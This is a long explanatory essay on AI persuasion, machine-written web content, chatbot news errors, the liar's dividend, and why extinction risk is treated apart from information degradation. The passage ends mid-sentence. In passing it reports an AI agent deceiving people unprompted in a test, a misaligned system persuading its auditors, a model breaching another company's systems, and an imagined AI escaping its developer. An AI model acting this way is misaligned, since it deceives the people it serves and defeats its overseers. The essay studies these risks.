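The experiments show that AI can persuade strangers in text at least as well as skilled professionals, and AISI's test shows that an agent can deceive people without being told to. A superintelligence that fooled whole societies would have to combine these abilities and sustain the deception for months or years, among many people who could talk to one another. No experiment has shown anything close to this. The agent in AISI's test tried for about three days and failed to convince the person it most needed.

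The measured trends, if extended, fall short of mind control. In the 2025 British study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. If that continued, a model trained with a million times as much would gain about 9.5 points. This would be a formidable advantage in an election, but most people with firm opinions would keep them. Writing faster would add little, since the AI already replies in under a second and people can read only so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues add that there may be firm psychological limits to how far anyone's views can move.

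These figures are not an upper limit, because the experiments left out most of what a determined deceiver would use. The chatbots could not offer bribes, forge documents, pose as a participant's sister or spend six months becoming a friend. A superintelligence might also find methods of persuasion completely unlike today's. But participants also could not hear an opponent's reply during the conversation, as voters usually can, or ask a second AI to check the claims, which may have made them easier to persuade. It is hard to say which omissions matter more.

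The difficulty of getting attention would also protect some people much less than others. Most voters can ignore a political chatbot, but an engineer who checks an AI's work, or an official who relies on its advice, reads long AI-written explanations as part of the job. Hackenburg's team warned in 2026 that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Knowing the subject may not help much. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. But the participants could judge the claims only from what they read in a chat window. An engineer can run the program and an official can ask for the original documents, just as the maintainer in July could inspect the code as well as read the messages urging approval.

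## How information degrades gradually without a superintelligence

Checks such as asking for the original documents work only if a reliable original exists, the doubter can find it, and the doubter thinks the search is worth the effort. Gradual information degradation weakens these checks through several processes that can worsen one another.

### Cheap synthetic content

A publisher who wanted a thousand articles about drinking water once had to pay people to write them. A language model can write them for almost nothing, so a website can make a profit even if each page earns only a few pence from advertising. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), a paper on websites of mostly machine-written text, notes that some of them seem to exist for the advertising revenue. Their publishers have little reason to check the articles, because visitors see the advertisements whether or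 not the text is true.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They used two detectors, programs that look for wording typical of AI. Detectors sometimes flag human writing or miss AI writing, so the researchers corrected for both kinds of error. They estimated the rate of false alarms by running the detectors on pages saved before 2022, when there was very little AI writing to find.

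Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used one detector on 490,000 English-language pages and made no similar correction. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite looked only at English-language articles and lists.

| Who | What they examined | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Public webpages in any language, August 2026 | About 24% |
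| Pew Research Center | English-language webpages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The pages in that sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles and lists, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

Visokay's team added an estimate of the AI pages that detectors miss and left out pages with very little text, but these differences may not fully explain the gap between 10% and 24%. The team's margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, covers only the errors they modelled, so the true share could lie outside it.

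Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stopped growing, while Visokay's team found faster growth. These findings may be compatible, because if half of new pages contain AI text and most old pages don't, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages arrive. Neither count comes close to a 2022 forecast by the European police agency Europol that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

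AI text also isn't necessarily false. In Visokay's sample, 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least connected sites include those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, and businesses like these can use AI to edit a price list without making the truth harder to find.

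Developers train new models partly on web text, some of which earlier models wrote, so new models can pick up earlier models' mistakes and spread them to more pages. Developers can counter this by filtering their training data, and search engines can favour sites with a good record. Readers who stay on well-connected sites already see less AI text.

### Reliance on AI assistants

Asking an assistant about the news is quicker than reading three articles. About 7% of people who follow news online used an assistant for it in 2025, and 15% of those under 25 did, according to a survey cited in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

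For that report, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, most often with sources (31%) or accuracy (20%). When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's answer used a satirical radio segment as evidence.

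The headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) is too strong, because the 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or wrong source. Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. The graders were not neutral, since they worked for broadcasters that compete with assistants for an audience. Still, Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish repeat of the study. The assistants seem to be improving. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the first and second rounds.

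Newer models do well on clear questions about the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026. They used 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from each day's BBC stories. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right. On a later day's questions, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

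The models did much worse when a question contained a small false detail. Models that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly got only 19–70% of these right, and the weakest accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People who need information often misremember part of the story. For example, a resident might ask why the utility found lead in the water, when it had found none, and get a confident explanation.

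The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive political questions. Out-of-date answers were a recurring problem. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that chatbots give right and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

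Chatbots seem to do worse on questions about current rumours. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content circulating online, even after its fact-checkers had written about that content. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but subtly made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate through poor judgement and missing context.

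As an AI assistant becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. Someone who asks ten questions a day of an assistant that is right 95% of the time gets a wrong answer about every two days. After weeks of mostly good answers, they may stop checking the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Independent tests such as Full Fact's could limit the harm. Assistants could also help by looking up changeable facts each time and showing the date of the source.

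### Less money for checked information

Many news organisations depend on visitors, who see advertisements or decide to subscribe. If an assistant or search engine answers a reader's question, the reader may never visit the news site. According to the EBU and BBC report, the *Financial Times* has seen 25–30% fewer readers arriving through search. This figure covers only one newspaper and doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused. If a local paper got half its visits from search, a 30% fall in those visits would reduce its total by 15%, which could force a small newsroom to cut a reporter.

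The newspaper may then use AI to save money. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The auditors detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. AI can help a reporter turn notes into an article, but it can't attend a council meeting that the newspaper no longer sends anyone to. As original reporting shrinks, AI assistants have less of it to draw on and may fall back on press releases or other machine-written pages.

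A newspaper can also lose trust because of someone else's mistake. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

AI companies have some reason to help pay for reporting, because their products need it. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news organisations they cited. Licence fees could benefit both AI companies and news publishers. The fees are less likely to save a small local paper, because articles that matter a great deal to one town add very little to an AI company's income. Public funding or donations might have to cover that reporting.

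### Converging answers

Suppose someone consults three sources, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand cases. If all three copied the same article, they will all be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable. Answers can converge in this way when millions of people use a few AI models, or when an assistant searches the web and finds pages that another assistant wrote.

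The chatbots in Suzgun's study answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. English articles often gave different details from the Hindi report on which the question was based, so a reader in India could miss what a local journalist had found.

But Suzgun and colleagues also found that different chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same events, so someone who compared two of them would get a partly independent check. People who use only one chatbot benefit less from this variety, and users of different chatbots could end up with different accounts of the news. The evidence better supports the worry that chatbots neglect local sources than the claim that all AI answers are becoming the same.

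Pew's analysis shows writing becoming more alike. The kind of dash AI favours appears about twice as often on webpages as it did in 2023. This is a change in style, and people can express very different beliefs in similar prose. To keep the content varied, assistants could search in the language of the place a question is about and show when several pages rely on the same original report.

### Giving up on verification

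Checking a claim takes time. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *L* the loss from believing it if it is false, and *r* the chance that checking would reveal the truth. Checking is worth about *p* × *L* × *r*. Suppose 10% of claims like this are false, believing a false one costs the reader £50, and checking reveals the truth 90% of the time. A check is worth £4.50, so it makes sense if it takes £3 worth of the reader's time.

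Now suppose falsehoods become twice as common, but checks succeed only 25% of the time because sources are unreliable. A check is then worth £2.50, so the reader should skip it. People could therefore check less as falsehoods spread, without becoming lazier or more gullible.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of dangers from AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call the psychological side of this "epistemic learned helplessness", meaning that people stop looking for the truth because it seems futile. Two survey results suggest confusion and misplaced confidence, though neither shows that people have stopped checking. In one, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, about a third of American adults who get news from chatbots found it hard to tell what was true. In the other, just over a third of adults in Britain told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, a level of trust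 that the error rates don't justify.

If readers gave up, publishers would gain less from being accurate, and accuracy would probably fall further. The best protection is for someone to check on behalf of everyone else. A laboratory that publishes its water tests saves thousands of residents from running their own. But this works only if residents trust the laboratory, and Grey and Segerie warn that trust in fact-checking organisations has been falling.

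### The liar's dividend

Suppose a genuine recording shows a minister accepting a bribe, and she says that AI made it. Twenty years ago, hardly anyone would have believed her. Once convincing fakes are common, people who can't examine the recording have some reason to doubt it. The advantage this gives to guilty people is called the liar's dividend. The minister can benefit from it even if nobody has ever made a fake of her, as long as the public knows such fakes exist.

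*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, distinguishes deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from "perceived" deepfakes, which lead them to reject something true. It explains the public's reaction there mainly through motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. On this view, the minister's supporters accept her denial because they want to, and her opponents would have believed the recording even if it had been fake. Proof that the recording is real might then persuade undecided voters but few of her supporters.

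The liar's dividend can grow because each successful denial encourages other politicians to try one, and each fake that journalists expose makes the next denial more plausible. Even a well-meant campaign warning about deepfakes could help liars if it taught people to distrust recordings without showing them how to check.

Since 20 February 2026, India has required online platforms to label synthetic content prominently and embed permanent markers that show where it came from, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This helps identify fakes whose makers obey the law, but a forger may not, so an unlabelled recording could still be fake. The minister's accusers would have a stronger case with positive evidence that the recording is real, such as the original file, a second recording from another phone or a bank record of the payment. Lying would also become less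 attractive if voters punished politicians for false denials as well as for bribes.

It is hard to measure how much of this is new. Politicians denied true reports long before AI, and their supporters often believed them.

### Why nobody has to intend the result

Grey and Segerie describe how small decisions that make business sense could add up to "epistemic erosion", their term for a decline in society's ability to tell fact from fiction. A newspaper uses AI to cut costs. A platform installs a filter against harmful content, which ends up favouring text that looks trustworthy over text that is. A research institute uses AI to publish faster. Each organisation gets most of the benefit of its decision, while everyone who needs reliable information shares the harm. A newspaper whose editor refuses to use AI may go out of business, leaving the less careful papers in the market.

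Some people pollute the information environment deliberately, but Grey and Segerie think these ordinary pressures are the subtler risk. They explain well why good intentions may not be enough, but are less convincing on how far the process has gone. They write that distinguishing fact from fiction may become "effectively impossible", but they illustrate this with examples rather than measurements. Some conditions have improved, such as chatbots' accuracy on same-day news.

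Social media is a precedent for harm that nobody designs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which people praised for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. A platform could make the public angrier this way without anyone intending it, just by letting people reward one another's posts and perhaps showing popular posts to more people.

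Li and colleagues suggest that similar feedback could arise in conversations with AI. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and would pass a safety test, and a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make others harder to consider.

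They call the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect". A dangerous answer leaves a record that investigators can examine, but a slow loss of independent judgement may not, and it could have many causes besides AI. They also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful. In a four-week trial they cite, the type of chatbot and conversation participants were assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but their problems may have led them to use it more. The comparison with social media is therefore a good guide to what researchers should measure, but it does not establish that AI is having the same effects.

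### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Deepfakes received 0.5% of all views on X in the week around the 2025 Canadian election, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%, although many people had expected AI fakes to swamp elections. These figures come from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, for which Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) searched 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their detector flagged 5.9% of the images. In a separate test it had caught 77.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images, which would put the true share of deepfakes at about 6.6%. About half of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics.

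A related argument is that demand, rather than supply, limits how much false content people take in. Someone who reads twenty articles a day will still read about twenty if the number available increases a thousandfold. People who wanted to believe in a miracle cure could already find more articles about it than they had time to read. The Canadian results fit this argument, since fakes were easy to make but most found few viewers.

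The argument works less well for assistants, because their users can receive false information without wanting any. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers in Britain receive, some answers from Gemini and Claude gave an out-of-date figure as if it were current, according to TRT Haber. A person who asks that question wants the right number, so the limit on errors is the quality of the assistant.

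The experiment with an AI tutor showed that AI can also correct false beliefs, though its advantage over a textbook may not last. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best earlier systems scored only about 70–80% on comparable tests of current events. A chatbot that gets most questions right is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have relied on rumours, even if a careful newspaper would be better.

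The Canadian evidence favours the sceptics about a flood of election fakes, though it covers only one week in a country with established news organisations, and it measures what people saw rather than what they believed. But Livernoche's team also found that realistic fabricated images, though fairly rare, received more views than most kinds of political deepfake. The researchers think a few believable fakes are a greater threat than many crude ones.

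Counts of fake images and measurements of AI text and assistant errors are of little use for tracking slower processes, such as newspapers no longer sending reporters to the courthouse or readers no longer opening links. The evidence on those processes is thinner. The measurements also don't show whether people's beliefs have become less accurate overall. Gradual degradation is a plausible danger, and parts of it can be measured, but no one has demonstrated a general decline.

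### The worst credible outcome

The worst credible outcome is a society that still has accurate information but can no longer use it to settle disputes. A town might vote against replacing its lead pipes because half the residents think the test results are fake. A mayor who had hidden those results could win re-election by dismissing leaked documents as AI forgeries. Such failures across a country would produce bad policies and leave voters unable to tell which politicians to blame.

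Science would slow down too. Grey and Segerie imagine new papers citing earlier ones that contain synthetic data and invented references. If researchers couldn't tell which results were sound, they would have to repeat many experiments before building on the results. A laboratory that spent half its time doing this would make discoveries about half as fast.

A society could repair some of the damage quickly. Developers can update an assistant that gives the wrong prime minister, and governments can fund public records. Old archives would also help, because later AI text doesn't alter a copy that a library saved in 2015. Training reporters to replace those who had left would take longer, and regaining the trust of people who had learned to doubt everything would take longer still. Some losses would be permanent, because the town couldn't go back and collect a water sample that nobody took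 in 2031.

Such a society could suffer many avoidable deaths. People might drink contaminated water, refuse a vaccine that works or support a war on false grounds. But a false belief kills only through some physical cause, which would not reach everyone. Communities have different water supplies and make different mistakes, and people can see their neighbours falling ill without help from a newspaper or an AI assistant. For most of history, hardly anyone could check a report from a distant country, yet humanity survived. Extinction would still require some other disaster that also killed people who had never believed the false information.

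## Why extinction and information degradation are treated as separate risks

Researchers, companies and lawmakers put extinction and information degradation in different categories largely because extinction would leave nobody to recover. If a society could no longer settle disputes with evidence, some of its people might still repair the damage. The two risks also differ in other ways, some only in degree.

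| | Extinction from superintelligence | Gradual information degradation | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people it harms | Everyone alive | Possibly billions, most of them mildly | Degree among the living; kind if people not yet born also count |
| Whether recovery is possible | No | Usually, though some losses are permanent | Kind |
| Whether an agent directs it | Yes, a misaligned AI, even if the deaths are a side effect of its plans | No, many people and systems contribute without a shared plan | Kind |
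| How fast it comes | Perhaps months or years once an AI is strong enough | Years or decades | Degree |
| What evidence exists now | Theory, and tests on much weaker systems | Measurements of some parts of the process | Degree |
| What would prevent it | Aligning superintelligence, keeping control of it or not building it | Paying for reporting, improving assistants, proving where content came from | Mostly kind, with some overlap |

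### Differences of kind and of degree

Suppose bad information caused one extra death a year for every 10,000 people, through refused vaccines, unsafe water and quack cures. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean 800,000 deaths a year, or 16 million over twenty years. Extinction would kill 500 times as many. Governments already compare harms of very different sizes by counting deaths, and they could compare these two risks the same way.

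A society that can recover differs in kind from one with no survivors. Grey and Segerie use recovery to separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's people but allows eventual recovery, as with the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. They also count the failure of democratic institutions due to AI-powered disinformation as catastrophic. A dictatorship that controlled all information forever would prevent recovery, but somebody would have to run it, so it would not be an unplanned decline.

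A misaligned superintelligence would also adapt to people's attempts to stop it. If banks learned to recognise its front companies, it could set up better ones. Individual propagandists adapt too, but no central planner coordinates them or looks for a way around every newspaper and laboratory at once. Grey and Segerie call such diffuse harms systemic, and argue that ordinary systems of accountability work poorly when responsibility is spread across so many actors. They concede that their categories overlap, and that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue don't fit neatly into any of them.

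Speed is a weaker basis for separating the two risks, because either could happen quickly or slowly. The AI in the story of Sable takes about three years to go from escaping its company to killing everyone, while the imagined town takes twenty years to lose its ways of checking the water. But an AI that had secured its power could wait centuries to do the same, and a city could lose its only newspaper in an afternoon.

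Researchers also have to extrapolate to the worst form of both risks, so the evidence for them differs less than it may seem. They can study superintelligence only through theory and weaker systems. They can count machine-written webpages and grade chatbots' answers, but they have not observed the worst form of information degradation.

The two risks mostly need different remedies. A town could save its newspaper without making superintelligence any safer, and a company could align a superintelligence perfectly while carelessly run websites kept filling up with errors. Some measures would help with both, such as training AI systems not to deceive people and keeping original documents where officials can check them without an AI.

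### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would say the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

With eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. Counting only these deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was worse because of what the 80 million survivors might make possible. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. His argument depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they died out within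 a century, the two wars would be almost equally bad.

Parfit expected two very different groups to accept his conclusion. Classical utilitarians care about the total amount of happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Other people think the mere sum of happiness has little value, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They could accept Parfit's conclusion if humanity's greatest achievements lie in the future. They also have a strong reason to worry about information degradation, because science and moral progress both suffer when people can't tell which claims are true. A thousand-year decline could prevent much of what they value, even if the population stayed the same.

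The main reply is that people who never exist don't lose anything. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but never did. On views that give little or no weight to such possible people, nobody is missing out on that child's life. The same would be true of the trillions of people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Roberts explains that on the view of antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, people would be obliged to choose extinction even if future people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. Bostrom acknowledges that his definition of an extinction disaster instead assumes that being alive is not worse than never existing.

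Ignoring possible people also leads to a problem, which Parfit describes in the same chapter. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that changes where people live and work, and therefore who meets and which children are born. Three centuries later, an accident caused by the policy kills thousands of people who would never have existed without that policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong. The same reasoning would excuse a generation that let public records rot, since losing the records might also change who was born later. Parfit admitted that he had found no theory that could explain what was wrong with such choices. Neither ignoring possible people nor counting them fully has therefore been adequately justified.

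How much future people count can greatly change what someone should do. A speaker in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue on the blog Cold Takes, compares preventing 10,000 early deaths today with reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million. If everyone who could ever live counts, the speaker says, the reduction helps about 100 million people. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it saves about 80 lives on average, and preventing the 10,000 deaths is far better.

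Extinction would be worse than information degradation on either view, because it would kill everyone now alive. But probability matters much more to someone who counts only living people. If information degradation were certain to cause the 16 million deaths in the earlier illustration, a 0.2% risk of extinction would kill as many people on average. Someone who also counted every possible future person would prioritize extinction even if its risk were much smaller.

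### No second try

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error. People usually deal with a hazard by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Plagues, earthquakes and car accidents have happened often enough for this to work. Extinction can happen only once, and it would leave nobody to learn from it.

Trial and error works for many information failures because people survive to correct them. Suppose a country has a 1-in-200 chance each year of an information disaster, such as an election decided by a forgery. The chance of at least one such disaster in a century is 39%, but the country could tighten its rules after it happened. A 1-in-200 yearly chance of extinction also gives a 39% chance over a century, but nobody would be left to tighten the rules. A society could therefore reasonably tolerate the information risk while it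 experimented with solutions, yet refuse the extinction risk.

The reply is that weaker AI systems will fail first, and developers can learn from those failures. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Tests can also give a warning before a system does harm. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra.

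These warnings led to precautions, although OpenAI still began to release Astra in September. Such warnings are useful only if the weak system fails in a similar way to the strong one and people respond. For example, catching an AI that steals money clumsily may not prepare investigators to catch one that steals skillfully. Stuart Russell doubts that small incidents will be enough, and told AFP that governments might act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", Prothom Alo reported. A UK House of Lords committee also noted a lack of early-warning indicators for the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI capabilities, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

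The reply therefore weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. People can learn about extinction risk from lesser disasters, but they have to guess how closely those disasters resemble the one they fear. They don't automatically learn from information failures either. An official inquiry can investigate a forged recording that decided an election, but nobody opens an inquiry when readers gradually stop checking sources.

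### Where the division came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper counted some slow disasters as existential risks alongside the fast ones. It sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is a personal risk and a recession in one country is a local one, but people can recover from both. A genocide is also local, but it is "terminal", meaning it destroys the group or cripples it irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so a worldwide dark age that eventually ended would not qualify.

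Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes, which differ partly in speed. A "bang" is fairly sudden, while a "whimper" is gradual. Two of the classes involve what he calls a posthuman civilisation, meaning a civilisation far more advanced than ours.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem |
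| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never become posthuman | An unshakeable world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses the things people value | Evolutionary competition erodes its core values |

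Superintelligence appears in both the first and third classes, because a takeover might or might not kill everyone. Information degradation isn't on Bostrom's list. It is slow like a whimper, but a whimper can begin only after a posthuman civilisation exists. The closest match is a crunch in which society settles into a stable state that permanently prevents progress, and Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. But he warned that a whimper might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so choices in the near future could decide an outcome in the distant future. The same argument could apply to a slow loss of reliable information, if someone could show that the loss would become permanent.

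Later definitions put more emphasis on sudden events. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Ord explicitly excluded combinations of events that are bad only in total, so under his definition many small harms can't add up to an existential catastrophe, however much damage they do.

The division became a public argument in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. In a CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, he said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and that hers were not "existentially serious". He was right in the narrow sense that a lending system that rejects thousands of applicants because of their race does not threaten humanity's survival. But people who have spent years studying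 such systems could easily hear the remark as a judgment that their work mattered less.

Kasirzadeh, who argues that smaller harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, suggests that the two risks are also treated separately for social reasons. Extinction researchers mostly thought of AI as an agent acting on its environment, while researchers on social harms studied many other kinds of system. Several leading voices on extinction also belonged to movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which some researchers on social harms considered irrelevant or objectionable.

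### The division in company rules and law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its most advanced models. The 2023 version tracked persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, recalls that its highest level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a capability now has to meet five criteria:

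1. There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure it.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Nobody could have caused that harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria. Gradual information degradation clearly has trouble meeting the fifth, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because its effects arrive slowly and people can usually remedy some of them. It also has trouble meeting the second, that the risk be measurable. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves someone's opinion in ten minutes, but not how much a million such conversations would harm a country.

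OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. The 2025 framework still covers models that deceive the people or systems monitoring them, under a research category called "Undermining Safeguards". OpenAI thus treats deceiving a model's overseers, which could lead to a loss of control, separately from persuading the public.

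Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided on the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others voicing concerns. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but said this did not excuse OpenAI from dealing with them too. When he put the company's argument to its own o3 model, the response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

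By August 2026, OpenAI was also using a separate set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), it covers manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. The company's rules therefore included manipulation again. The same month, The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

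In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The framework deals separately with misaligned models that might resist operators' attempts to direct or shut them down.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar distinction. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four specified risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs.

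That wording covers only part of information degradation. It leaves out an assistant that makes unintentional mistakes, or a newspaper that replaces its reporters with a chatbot, because neither strategically distorts anyone's beliefs. A model could pass every test for manipulation and still make reliable information harder to find.

The EU's AI Act addresses another part of the problem by requiring developers to add machine-detectable marks to synthetic sound, images, video and text, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers can learn from these labels where something came from, but not whether it is true. For example, a false flood warning written by a human columnist would not need a label, even though an accurate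 one written by AI might.

The campaign against superintelligence does not address information degradation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Even if every government adopted the ban, today's chatbots could still give wrong answers. The Institute's safety index does cover both kinds of risk, grading companies separately for current harms and for existential safety. Grey and Segerie report that no company scored above a D for existential safety in the summer 2025 edition.

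Experts also seem to divide their concern between the two risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Disinformation and influence received 22.1%, while loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities each received 21.6%. The five-year period probably favoured harms that already exist over those that depend on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how the experts would rank the risks over a century.

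### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering. The House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as disinformation. Prothom Alo described the same complaint in September 2026, along with the suspicion that frightening warnings help AI companies attract investors.

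*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from harms that AI already causes. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did attract investment, more money for AI would not necessarily mean less work on bias or false information. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

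In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives distract ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes and rated their likelihood and impact.

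Participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. Headlines about extinction raised their rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on how people rated immediate harms were mixed:

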